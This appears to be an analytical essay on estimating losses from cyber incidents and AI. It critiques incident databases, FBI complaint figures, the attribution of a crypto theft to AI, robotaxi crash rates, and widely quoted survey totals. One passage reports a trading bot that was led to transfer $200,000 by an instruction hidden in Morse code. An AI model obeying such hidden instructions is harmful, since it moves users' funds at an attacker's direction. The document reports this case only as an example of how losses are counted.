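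The second calculation assumes that every large customer earned nothing for the full 12 hours and recovered none of the lost revenue later. This is unlikely for services such as Venmo, whose users can come back later. However, CyberCube's estimate can't be used to correct the hourly figures because it leaves out uninsured losses, which those figures are meant to include.

Actuarial Review later wrote that the affected organisations had incurred between $38 million and $581 million in insurance losses, but CyberCube's range was a forecast published before anyone had counted the claims.

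### Jaguar Land Rover and its suppliers

The attack on JLR was deliberate, but it had the same effect as a long outage. JLR said in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), dated 2 September, that it had shut down its systems to limit the damage and that production was severely disrupted. Three weeks later, it extended the production halt to 1 October. On 29 September, it announced that some manufacturing would resume in the coming days.

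In October, the Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), an independent British non-profit that grades cyber incidents by their cost, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover had cost the UK £1.9 billion. MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025) reports that production stopped for five weeks and that 5,000 businesses were affected.

The CMC's method is broader than Parametrix's because it includes losses in the supply chain. It uses six measures of cost, including lost business, the response to the attack, rebuilding computer systems, and lost business at suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. Most of the total comes from lost manufacturing output.

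Adding JLR's lost sales to its suppliers' lost sales would count the parts in each unbuilt car twice. An analyst can avoid this by counting each company's lost profit plus the wages and rent it still has to pay.

The CMC estimated the loss at between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion. BusinessCloud reports that the range depends on how quickly JLR could restore its operations, so it covers only one source of uncertainty. According to Wells (2025), the CMC separately noted that the loss could be higher if the attack had seriously affected operational technology, the computers that control machinery.

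The CMC also placed the attack in Category 3 of its five-point scale, which covers losses of £1 billion to £5 billion, according to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025). The category is much more likely to be right than the exact figure, since it would still be correct if the true cost were just over half the estimate or more than twice as high.

Production recovered later could change the result considerably. The CMC assumed that JLR would return to full production in January 2026, but returning to the normal rate does not make up for the missing cars. For example, a factory that builds 1,000 cars a day and closes for 25 working days loses 25,000 cars. If it then runs 10 percent above its normal rate for 125 working days, it recovers 12,500 of them, which halves the lost output, although overtime adds to the cost. An analyst working in October can't know whether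 such a recovery will happen.

JLR's later sales offer only a rough check. TechRadar's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack could be the costliest in UK history* reports that sales to dealers were down 24.2 percent on the previous year. But the Jaguar brand was going through a transformation at the time, so the previous year's sales are a poor guide to what JLR would have sold without the attack. The fall also includes both cars delivered late and cars never built.

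The suppliers' losses are even harder to verify. If a third of the £1.9 billion fell on the 5,000 other businesses, they lost an average of about £127,000 each. A loss of that size could close a small parts maker but might never appear as a separate item in published accounts.

TechRadar also wrongly reported that the attack had cost "the company" £1.9 billion and that £1.5 billion of this came from government loans. The £1.9 billion is the CMC's estimate for the whole country, including the suppliers. As teiss explains, the £1.5 billion was a loan, and the government guaranteed most of the repayment. The loan helped JLR survive the losses, but it doesn't count as one of them because JLR has to pay it back.

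### Adding events up to a year

An analyst with estimates for enough events could try to add them up to a yearly total. Guy Carpenter took a step toward this by listing five mid-sized cyber events between May 2023 and July 2024, which it called "Kitty Cats" because they were small catastrophes. It calculated that five such events in one contract period could cost insurers more than 10 percent of their premiums, or about $1.6 billion.

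Such a sum depends on which events are included. PERILS includes an event only if it costs American insurers more than $500 million. The AWS outage would qualify only if its cost were near the top of CyberCube's range, so a small change in one estimate could change the yearly total by half a billion dollars. When the index launched, no event since 2019 had passed the threshold, according to Insurance Insider's *Perils and CyberAcuView launch US cyber industry loss index*. A sum of qualifying events would have been zero for each of those years, even though insurers were paying cyber claims throughout.

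Ordinary interruptions are usually less severe than the events that make the news, but there are so many that they could cost more in total. At Parametrix's rate of about 300 reports per workday, the technology companies it monitors would report about 75,000 interruptions over 250 workdays. The 400 additional reports on the day of the CrowdStrike outage are about half a percent of that. Of the companies reporting ordinary interruptions, 18 percent called theirs critical, compared with 39 percent during the outage.

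Multiplying a count of incidents by a single average cost would not solve this. In Willis's ransomware data, attacks on a company's own systems made up 58 percent of the incidents that clients reported and 95 percent of the costs. The other incidents began at a supplier. Direct attacks therefore cost about 14 times as much on average as those that began at a supplier, and an analyst who applied that higher average to every incident would overstate the total by almost two thirds. An estimate also depends on whether it uses the ransom demanded, which averaged $3.8 million, or the ransom paid, which averaged $1.5 million.

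Very rare events cause the opposite error. CyberCube's model includes a loss of 234 percent of annual premiums, or about $35 billion, once in 200 years. A total based on the past five or ten years would almost certainly leave such an event out. CyberCube also estimated that losses on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage should occur once every two to six years, and said the outage could be the largest insured cyber loss in 20 years. Both can be true because far more companies now have cyber insurance, which also makes past claims a poor guide to future ones.

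A yearly sum of known events can still help check the larger totals. CISQ put the cost of operational software failures in the United States at $1.8 trillion for 2022. That equals the cost of 333 outages like CrowdStrike's, as estimated by Parametrix, or almost one a day. Cybercrime was forecast to cost the world $6 trillion in a year, which equals the cost of about 2,400 attacks like the one on JLR, the costliest in British history.

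Well-known disasters can therefore account for only a small part of either total. The rest would have to come from ordinary failures and crimes, and the estimates for single events give almost no evidence of what those cost.

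## Deciding which losses AI caused

Nobody doubted that CrowdStrike's update had caused the outage of July 2024, so analysts only had to estimate what it cost. It is often unclear whether AI caused the losses that people blame on it. A fraudster who cloned a voice might have fooled the same victim with his own voice. A lawyer who spends an hour correcting an AI-written contract may still finish sooner than if she had written it herself. Anyone adding up AI losses has to decide which kinds to include, how much of each to attribute to AI, and what would have happened without it.

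### Four kinds of loss

The table separates four kinds of AI loss. The robot, the deepfake (a fake video of a real person) and the court filing are real cases, which *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists from press reports. The abandoned project is an invented example.

| Kind of loss | Example | What might have happened without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A delivery robot crashes into a bus shelter in Chicago | A human courier makes the delivery and could also have an accident |
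| Misuse | A Canadian woman loses $14,000 to a scam with a deepfake of the YouTube star MrBeast | Scammers try the same trick with an ordinary advertisement |
| Poor output that someone must correct | A law firm files a bankruptcy motion that contains AI-generated errors | Lawyers write the motion more slowly and make their own mistakes |
| Failed investment | A retailer abandons an AI stock-ordering system after spending $2 million | The retailer spends the money on another project, which could also fail |

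These losses need some adjustment before they can be added together. The $14,000 is mostly a transfer to a criminal, while the bus shelter is a loss to everyone. For poor output, a gross loss can even be a net gain. If an accountant would take five hours to write a report alone, but takes one hour to produce it with AI and two more to correct it, the gross loss is the two hours of corrections, but the net result is a gain of two hours. Estimates of failed investment have the same problem as CISQ's estimate for unsuccessful projects, because an abandoned system isn't always a total loss.

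Some cases fit more than one kind. Atherton lists a report that a user of the social network X got a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens by hiding an instruction in Morse code. The user misused the bot, but the bot also malfunctioned by following the instruction. An analyst who adds a total for misuse to a total for malfunctions could count the $200,000 twice.

### What the incident databases record

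The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of harms and near misses involving AI. People submit news articles, court filings and other public documents, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors add later lawsuits or investigations to the existing entry, which helps prevent double counting.

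The guide excludes most service outages, as well as errors that someone catches in a private draft. The database therefore misses nearly all the everyday cost of checking and correcting AI output, and it would not normally include an abandoned AI project. Misuse is much better represented. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* sorted 133 incidents from 2025 and classed 61 percent as misuse and 27 percent as unreliable output. Those shares describe publicly recorded incidents and would be a poor basis for estimating how companies' AI losses divide among these categories.

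The guide's list of fields for an incident has no place for an amount of money. Editors sometimes put one in the title, but only seven of the first 122 incidents that Atherton lists for May to July 2026 have one there. The largest, $75 million, is the reported proceeds of scam networks linked to one software platform. The other six add up to about $1.4 million. A total built from these titles would therefore depend almost entirely on whether the platform's AI features had anything to do with the $75 million.

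The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that relies on software instead of editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then classify the event as an incident (actual harm), a hazard (possible harm) or neither. The OECD doesn't check whether the articles are accurate. It also gives the monitor's daily output as around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and an average of 30 in another.

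The monitor collects articles about an event for four days and is described as likely to misclassify later ones as separate events. Another step merges new entries that match old ones, but it won't catch every duplicate. A large theft can return to the news when the victim publishes a report, police freeze the money or someone sues. If each of these three returns produced a new entry, an analyst who added up the losses would count the theft four times.

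Some of the sums in the monitor's entries aren't losses. The OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) concerns $10.53 billion in risky funds that a cryptocurrency exchange reportedly blocked with the help of AI. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) groups together more than $600 million of thefts because attackers used AI for deepfakes, persuasion and finding security flaws. A program that added the dollar amounts from these two entries would produce a total of $11.1 billion in AI losses, and 95 percent of that would be money that AI had helped to protect.

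The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents taken from the AIID. The tracker is therefore not an independent third database, and agreement between it and the AIID can't confirm either one.

The tracker rates financial loss from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). These ratings can't be added up like sums of money, and they are rough. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks that about 20 percent of incidents had a severity rating that differed from a human's by one or two points. If each point stood for ten times as much money, a two-point error would change the estimated loss by a factor of 100.

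Human ratings are not a firm standard either. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two experts rated the same ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Ten incidents are too few to measure agreement precisely, but the result suggests that even experts reading the same reports can disagree about how bad the harm was.

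### Complaints to the FBI

Of these four sources, only the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center routinely collects dollar amounts. Its report for 2025 was the first to separate AI-related complaints. That year, 22,364 complaints "contained references to artificial intelligence", with $893 million in reported losses, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. The centre received 1,008,597 complaints in all, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to PPC Land.

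AI-related complaints therefore made up 2.2 percent of the complaints and 4.3 percent of the losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, compared with $21,000 for all complaints. The mix of crimes could explain this gap, even if AI doesn't make fraud more profitable. Investment scams accounted for $632 million, or 71 percent, of the AI-related losses but only 41 percent of all losses.

A complaint can refer to AI even if AI did not cause the loss. A victim may mention AI because a scammer used a deepfake, because the victim suspects one, or because the scammer offered shares in an imaginary AI company. The press has already blurred this distinction. PYMNTS called the whole $893 million "AI-driven" in its headline, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the $632 million as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud. Tricentis's count of failures in the news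 changed in a similar way, from assets that failures had "impacted" to revenue that companies had lost.

The FBI thinks its figure could be too low, iTnews also reports. That is plausible because a victim who never realises that a voice was fake has no reason to mention AI, and many victims never complain. So the $893 million includes some losses that AI didn't cause and omits some that it did, and we can't tell from the complaints alone which error is larger.

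Even if every complaint involved AI, AI would probably have caused only part of the losses, because some victims would have fallen for an ordinary phone call. Estimating that part would require data on how often the same kind of scam succeeds without AI.

### Why a rising count may not mean rising harm

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a count of incidents mixes three things together:

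**recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm reported**

Suppose people use a chatbot twice as much as last year, harm per conversation falls by a third, and journalists report a 50% larger share of the harm. The count of reported harms doubles (2 × ⅔ × 1.5), even though the average conversation is safer.

Changes in reporting can also push a trend down. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 paper on insuring AI, notes that public attention to AI leads to more reports, but that individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The OECD observes that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention. This share helps account for media interest in AI, but the number of AI news stories is a poor measure of how much people use AI.

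Editors' choices also affect incident counts. The AIID added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Atherton's earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), and 148 between May and July, a rise of 37 percent. But at least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed manipulated videos around an election there and searched earlier local press coverage. Without those 15, the rise is 23 percent. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

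Incident dates also distort the estimates. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 incidents from three databases to the securities filings of the companies involved. They could date only 1,036 by when the harm began, and for the other 865 they used the date in the database, which may be much later. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* puts the usual delay at days to months and proposes estimating how many incidents have happened but not yet been reported, as health agencies do for disease.

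This delay is a particular problem when only the company running the AI knows what happened. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a government website in June and the developer tells nobody until October. A count based on the summer's news will leave out the break-in. If three developers then review their records and publish 20 old cases in the same week, the count will jump in October, although the harm occurred months before. Disclosing cases can also make a company look more dangerous than one that hides them.

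Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents. In their filings, the companies warned of the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the press or to democratic processes. This gap is to be expected, because the filings are written for investors and a company has to disclose only what could matter to its finances.

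New laws do little to fill this gap. Mengesha and colleagues explain that under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents will go to different authorities, with no duty to combine or publish them. California requires reports only from a few developers of the most advanced AI, and only for the most serious events. It doesn't require publication either.

A single disclosure can outweigh everything else in a count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Their estimate of the number of conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, presumably mostly because three entries each summarise many cases. One of those three is based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Neither the sixfold rise in entries nor the rise of at least 5,000-fold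 in estimated conversations reliably measures how much more harm chatbots did.

### How much of the Binance theft to blame on AI

Better records would not settle what caused a loss. Hackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, according to *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (Slashdot, 2026). The next day, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported a commentator's view that the theft was a sign of a coming wave of AI hacking. Binance's own account, published on 3 November, gives AI a much smaller role.

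*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Binance's account. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance found the infection and replaced his computer, but by then the hackers had learned whom he worked with. In September, they contacted a colleague who was looking for a new job, interviewed him over several rounds for a job at an invented company, and gave him a coding test that contained malware.

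On 20 October, the hackers used this second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script and empty the exchange's wallets.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new part of the attack. He described the other elements as classic: a poisoned software package, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," he said. Segal has a reason to draw attention to fake interviews, because his company sells a product that looks for suspicious activity during video calls, but his description fits Binance's account.

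Whether the AI tool caused the loss depends on whether the hackers could have reached the last two developers without it, not on whether the tool was new. Neither Segal nor the press summaries of Binance's report settles this. The hackers already controlled one engineer's computer and had shown that they could wait for months, so another route seems quite possible.

The theft would probably pass the AIID's test, because without the tool it would not have happened in the same way. Atherton and McGregor stress that an AI system need not be the main cause. The test is sensible for deciding what to archive but bad for assigning losses. If all six elements were necessary, each of them passes, and separate totals for losses from fake recruiters, reused credentials, AI tools and so on would each include the full $6.34 billion. Adding those totals together would count the same loss six times, giving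 $38 billion.

An analyst could instead divide the loss equally among the six elements, or estimate how far the tool improved the hackers' chances. If they had a 40 percent chance of success without it and 50 percent with it, the tool accounts for a fifth of the expected loss:

**share due to AI = (chance with AI − chance without AI) / chance with AI**

The table applies each rule to the amount stolen and to what was left after authorities and companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November.

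| Rule | Share due to AI | Of $6.34 billion stolen | Of $3.49 billion not frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, because AI played a part | 100% | $6.34 billion | $3.49 billion |
| Change in the chance of success (invented odds) | 20% | $1.27 billion | $0.70 billion |
| Equal shares among six elements | 17% | $1.06 billion | $0.58 billion |
| None, because the hackers would have found another way | 0% | $0 | $0 |

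The chance-based rule is the soundest in principle, but nobody knows the odds it requires. Equal division doesn't need them, but its result depends on how finely someone divides the attack into elements. For example, counting the two infected computers separately would lower AI's share to a seventh.

Sinkewicz (2026), in *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto*, reported on 12 November that American authorities had frozen more than $2.7 billion. This may be largely the same money as the $2.85 billion, so subtracting both from the loss could make the estimate far too low. Binance has also replaced 98 percent of the affected assets, which protects its customers but moves the loss to Binance without reducing it.

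The choice of how much of this theft to attribute to AI could change a yearly total by more than all other AI losses combined. If those other losses in 2026 equalled the $893 million that the FBI recorded for 2025, the total would be $0.9 billion without the theft, about $2 billion with a sixth of it, and $7.2 billion with all of it. Counting all of it would show an eightfold rise in a year that depended entirely on how an analyst classified one tool.

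Losses are even harder to attribute to AI when the AI's error was failing to notice something. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) describes how Coinkite used AI tools to review the software in its Coldcard bitcoin wallets. The tools missed a flaw that thieves later exploited to steal more than $100 million from the wallets' owners. Relying on AI caused that loss only if Coinkite would otherwise have used a human reviewer who would have found the flaw.

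### Driverless cars and the sign of the total

Driverless cars are the best case for measuring net harm, because companies report their crashes and there are good records of how often human drivers crash. They also show how a gross count can mislead. Atherton's list for May to July 2026 has at least six incidents involving Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, including one in which a car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept away. The list can't include crashes that a human driver would have had but a Waymo car avoided, because there was nothing to report.

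A larger fleet will have more crashes even if each car is safer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this point about company reports and gives a baseline for human drivers. American police record about 6.7 million crashes a year over 3.2 trillion miles, or 2.1 per million miles.

Researchers at Waymo compared the crash rates of the company's cars and human drivers, using 7.1 million miles the cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 55 percent lower for crashes that police recorded and 80 percent lower for crashes with a reported injury. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper, the researchers extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

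More miles make the estimated crash rate more certain, because chance has a large effect when crashes are few. If a fleet has 100 crashes, the 95 percent interval for its true rate extends about 20 percent either side of the observed rate. With five crashes, the interval runs from about a third of the observed rate to more than twice that rate. Dividing the crashes into eleven types therefore shows where the cars do better but makes each result less certain.

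Even Waymo's whole record is too short to compare death rates reliably. Its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Human drivers have 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about two on average over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have roughly a one-in-ten chance of having no fatal crashes.

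One objection to the human benchmark is that the result depends on how much the researchers adjusted it for unreported crashes. Waymo has to report small crashes, but human drivers often don't, so the researchers raised the human rate. Suppose a robotaxi has 1.5 crashes per million miles. That is 29 percent below the recorded human rate of 2.1. If police record only two of every three human crashes, the true human rate is 3.15, and the robotaxi's rate is 52 percent lower.

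The comparison also depends on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles, because a collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Someone who counts every Waymo car in a collision and compares the result with 2.1 crashes per million miles could understate the human rate by almost half, which would make Waymo look worse than it is.

Waymo's cars also operate in a few cities and are newer than most cars on the road. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles accounted for both differences by comparing Waymo's cars with drivers in the same postal areas and, separately, with newer cars that have modern safety features.

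| Claims | Waymo compared with all drivers | Waymo compared with newer cars | Newer cars compared with all drivers (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% lower | 86% lower | about 14% lower |
| Bodily injury | 92% lower | 90% lower | about 20% lower |

Switching benchmarks changes the percentage reduction only slightly, but it has a larger effect on the number of claims avoided. For every 100 injury claims among all drivers, Waymo would have 8 and the newer cars about 80. Waymo therefore avoids 92 claims compared with all drivers and about 72 compared with the newer cars, 22 percent fewer. Claims data are also limited because the study counted claims against the party liable for a crash, which provides little information about crashes that were someone else's fault.

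None of these objections eliminates an advantage this large, and the crash reports and insurance claims agree on its direction. The next table shows how the advantage affects a total. It applies the national human rate and the 55 percent reduction to Waymo's 170.7 million miles and assumes an average cost of $20,000 per crash. The numbers are only illustrative, because the 55 percent is based on fewer miles and on a count of crashed vehicles.

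| | Crashes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars (gross harm) | 161 | $3.2 million |
| Human drivers over the same distance | 358 | $7.2 million |
| Difference (net harm) | −197 | −$3.9 million |

A list of AI losses would include the $3.2 million but not the $3.9 million of harm that, on these assumptions, the cars prevented. If the fleet grew tenfold and drove just as well, the recorded loss would rise to $32 million and the AI would look more harmful, even though it would have prevented $39 million of harm.

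This result assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile that a person would have driven. In practice some passengers would have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home, and the cars also drive empty between trips. If *s* is the share of robotaxi miles that replace human driving, then

**net crashes = miles × (robotaxi rate − *s* × human rate)**

With a crash rate 55 percent below the human one, the net figure is negative only if *s* is above 45 percent. If *s* is 40 percent, human drivers would have had 143 crashes instead of 358, and the robotaxis would have added a net 18 crashes. For crashes with injuries, where the reduction was 80 percent, the net figure is negative if *s* is above 20 percent. Robotaxis could therefore increase minor collisions in a city while reducing the number of people hurt.

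## Published totals for AI losses, rebuilt step by step

No records of losses from AI in offices or in fraud are as good as those of robotaxi crashes. The totals people quote come from a survey of executives, workers' memories of wasted time and a consultancy's forecast, and one of the most repeated has no known method.

### What executives told EY

The consulting firm EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives anonymously online. All had some responsibility for AI and worked in 21 countries for companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Ninety-nine percent reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and 64 percent reported losses of more than $1 million. Among companies that had experienced risks, the average loss was $4.4 million, which EY called a conservative estimate.

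An article on the same survey, EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, adds a total for everyone who answered:

**975 × $4.4 million ≈ $4.3 billion**

Strictly speaking, the average applies only to the 99 percent of companies with losses, which would give a total of $4.2 billion, but rounding could explain the difference. Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025) gives the combined losses as $4.4 billion, perhaps because Reuters confused the total with the average.

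The press release doesn't include the wording of the question or the period it covered. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* describes the British answers as losses over the past year. If answers from the other countries cover the same period, the $4.3 billion is an annual figure. If some executives counted all losses since their company first used AI, the total mixes one-year and multi-year figures.

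It is also unclear whether executives entered an amount or chose a band. EY compares companies that lost more than $10 million with those that lost $1 million or less, which would fit a question with bands. In that case, someone had to choose a dollar value for each band. The table uses invented shares, with 35 percent of companies losing up to $1 million, 49 percent losing $1 million to $10 million, and 15 percent losing more. The last two were chosen to add up to the published 64 percent that lost more than $1 million.

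| Value given to each band | Average loss | Total for 975 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest in each band ($0, $1 million, $10 million) | $2.0 million | $1.9 billion |
| Midpoints, with $10 million for the top band | $4.4 million | $4.3 billion |
| Midpoints, with $30 million for the top band | $7.4 million | $7.2 billion |

The middle row reproduces the published figures, but so would many other combinations. The published shares alone support only a much lower minimum. If 624 companies each lost more than $1 million, the total is at least $624 million.

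If executives typed in amounts, a single reported loss of $1 billion, real or mistyped, would add 23 percent to the total and raise the average from $4.4 million to $5.4 million. Bands would prevent that, but they would also hide a real loss of that size. One answer could affect the results for a single country even more. The British part of the survey covered 100 companies with an average loss of $3.9 million, so one company that lost $100 million would account for a quarter of the British total.

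EY's total is sounder than most because EY did not extrapolate beyond its respondents, but someone else easily could. Applying the average loss to the world's 2,000 largest companies gives $8.8 billion, and applying it to 10,000 large companies (a round number for illustration) gives $44 billion. In the second case, each $1 billion overstatement in the sample's total would add $10 billion to the result. The calculation would also assume that companies without an executive in charge of AI lose as much to it as companies with one.

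The bigger problem is what the executives counted as a loss. The risks they reported most often were breaches of AI regulations (57 percent), setbacks to sustainability goals (55 percent) and biased outputs (53 percent). In Britain, the sustainability problem was high energy use. Companies pay for electricity even when AI works perfectly, and a fine for breaking a regulation transfers money to the government. This broad definition of loss may explain why 99 percent of companies reported losses, when a study by the standards body BSI found that only three in four businesses had experienced an AI failure in the past year (Mills 2026, *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*).

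The estimate also had no baseline. Of the same executives, 79 percent reported gains in efficiency and productivity and 48 percent reported cost savings, but the $4.3 billion figure does not subtract any of these benefits. The average loss is plausible. For a company with $1 billion in revenue, it is 0.44 percent of a year's sales, and Oxford Economics put the cost of ordinary downtime at about $200 million a year for each of the 2,000 largest companies. The survey is decent evidence that most large companies with AI think it has caused them some loss, but poor evidence of how large those losses are.

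Mills also reports a 2026 figure from IBM of $5.39 million, but its unit is different: it is the average cost of a data breach involving "shadow AI". This term means AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. Calculating a total would require the number of such breaches, and estimating AI's share of the cost would require the cost of comparable breaches without shadow AI.

### The $67.4 billion for hallucinations

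A much larger estimate is for losses from hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents with confidence. The earliest traceable dated use is from 24 May 2025, when *The Hidden Cost Crisis* (Spivack, 2025) put these losses at $67.4 billion worldwide for 2024 and credited the figure to a website called AllAboutAI.

Later writers credited one another. Four Dots also named AllAboutAI, but Parekh's *$67.4 Billion in Losses Shows the Cost of Trusting AI Without Oversight* attributed the figure to research compiled by Four Dots. Roaming Pigs' *AI Hallucinations in the Enterprise* attributed it to "Nova Spivack's research", and in June 2026 FDM Group's *Is your AI lying to you?* introduced it with the words "Research shows". The credits that can be followed all lead to one website, though a reader who saw all of these sources might think that several teams had reached the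 same result.

No known source explains how the figure was calculated. None of these writers gives a sample, a definition of a loss or a calculation, so the figure cannot be rebuilt. Four Dots prints it shortly after saying that most organisations using AI have no structured process for measuring what hallucinations cost them. If so, it is hard to see what data could support a global total stated to the nearest $100 million.

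Blake's *AI Hallucinations Surge as Data Quality Falters* (2026) appeared sixteen months after Spivack and warned that the figure had a single source and no independent corroboration. Its headline still used the figure, and its summary added a projection that the cost would reach $112 billion "by 2025", although 2025 had ended nine months before the article was published.

The true cost could be lower or far higher, depending on what it includes. Roaming Pigs also claims that knowledge workers spend 4.3 hours a week checking AI output. At $50 an hour and 48 weeks a year, that is about $10,300 per worker, or $67.4 billion for about 6.5 million workers and more than $1 trillion for 100 million. Nobody can tell whether these numbers conflict without knowing whether the published $67.4 billion includes checking time.

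### Workslop, from hours to dollars

The estimate for "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance, so that a colleague has to repair it, is much easier to follow. In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers. About 40 percent had received workslop in the past month, and they reported spending an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes on each instance. The researchers used respondents' reported salaries to convert this time into a cost of $186 a month (Fortune, 2025).

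BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* shows the next step, which converts that amount into a yearly cost for a company with 10,000 employees:

**$186 × 12 months × 10,000 employees × 0.40 = $8.9 million**

The published result is $9 million, or "over $9 million" in some versions. The calculation would produce that total if slightly more than 40 percent of employees received workslop. The $186 applies only to those employees, but BetterUp also calls it a cost "per month per employee", as does AB magazine. Applying it to all 10,000 employees for a year would give $22 million.

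The number of instances a month is less clear. At an assumed $50 an hour, one instance costs about $93, so $186 a month would cover two. The researchers also estimated that 15.4 percent of all work received was workslop. At that rate, an employee who gets two instances a month receives only 13 pieces of work in total. An employee who receives five pieces every working day would get about 15 instances a month, spend 28 hours on them and cost the company more than $1,400. The survey's answers are therefore consistent only if people were thinking of a few substantial pieces of work rather than every email and document.

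The most important question is how long the same work took before AI. BetterUp reports that the 1 hour and 51 minutes was about 20 minutes more than the work would have taken if the sender had done it themselves. Counting only those 20 minutes reduces the company's yearly cost from $8.9 million to $1.6 million.

Even whether the company loses or gains time depends on what the comparison means. Suppose the sender spends 10 minutes producing the document with AI. If the other 91 minutes are what the sender would have needed to do the job properly, the company spends 121 minutes instead of 91 and loses half an hour. But the 91 minutes could also be what the recipient would have spent on a version written by hand. If writing it would have taken the sender an hour, the two of them would have spent 151 minutes without AI, so the company gains half an hour. In Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop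 Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers*, a Stanford professor says workslop differs from ordinary sloppy work because it takes no effort to create. That fairly describes the annoyance, but it also means that the sender saved time, which the $9 million figure doesn't account for.

Recipients may also blame AI for a bad document that a person wrote. But 53 percent of employees admitted sending workslop at least some of the time, which gives the recipients' reports some support and shows that the problem is common, even if its cost is uncertain.

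The research has since grown to nearly 2,300 workers in the United States, Canada and Britain. BetterUp now puts the cost for a 10,000-person organisation at more than 12 million Canadian dollars, which is not a one-third increase on the American figure because the currencies differ. Assuming 50 million desk workers, again a round number, the national total would be $45 billion a year by the gross method and $8 billion by the 20-minute method.

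### Deloitte's forecast of fraud

Deloitte's Center for Financial Services predicted that generative AI could help push yearly fraud losses in the United States to $40 billion by 2027. It started from $12.3 billion in 2023 and gave a growth rate of 32 percent a year. But four years of growth at that rate gives $37 billion, and reaching $40 billion would take 34 percent a year.

To make the forecast, Deloitte's specialists scored the 26 types of fraud that the FBI tracks on their exposure to generative AI. They then assigned growth rates to the types under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. Biometric Update reports about $22 billion for the conservative scenario, a little over half the headline figure.

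The starting point appears to be all the fraud in the FBI's records, whether or not it involved AI. The next table compares the path at 32 percent with what victims later reported. The 2024 figure comes from *Tracking the unseen* (2026), published by UNICRI, the United Nations' crime research institute, and the 2025 figures come from the FBI.

| Year | Forecast path | All losses reported to the FBI | Losses in complaints that refer to AI |
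|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.3 billion | | |
| 2024 | $16.2 billion | More than $16 billion | |
| 2025 | $21.4 billion | $20.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 2026 | $28.3 billion | | |
| 2027 | $37.3 billion | | |

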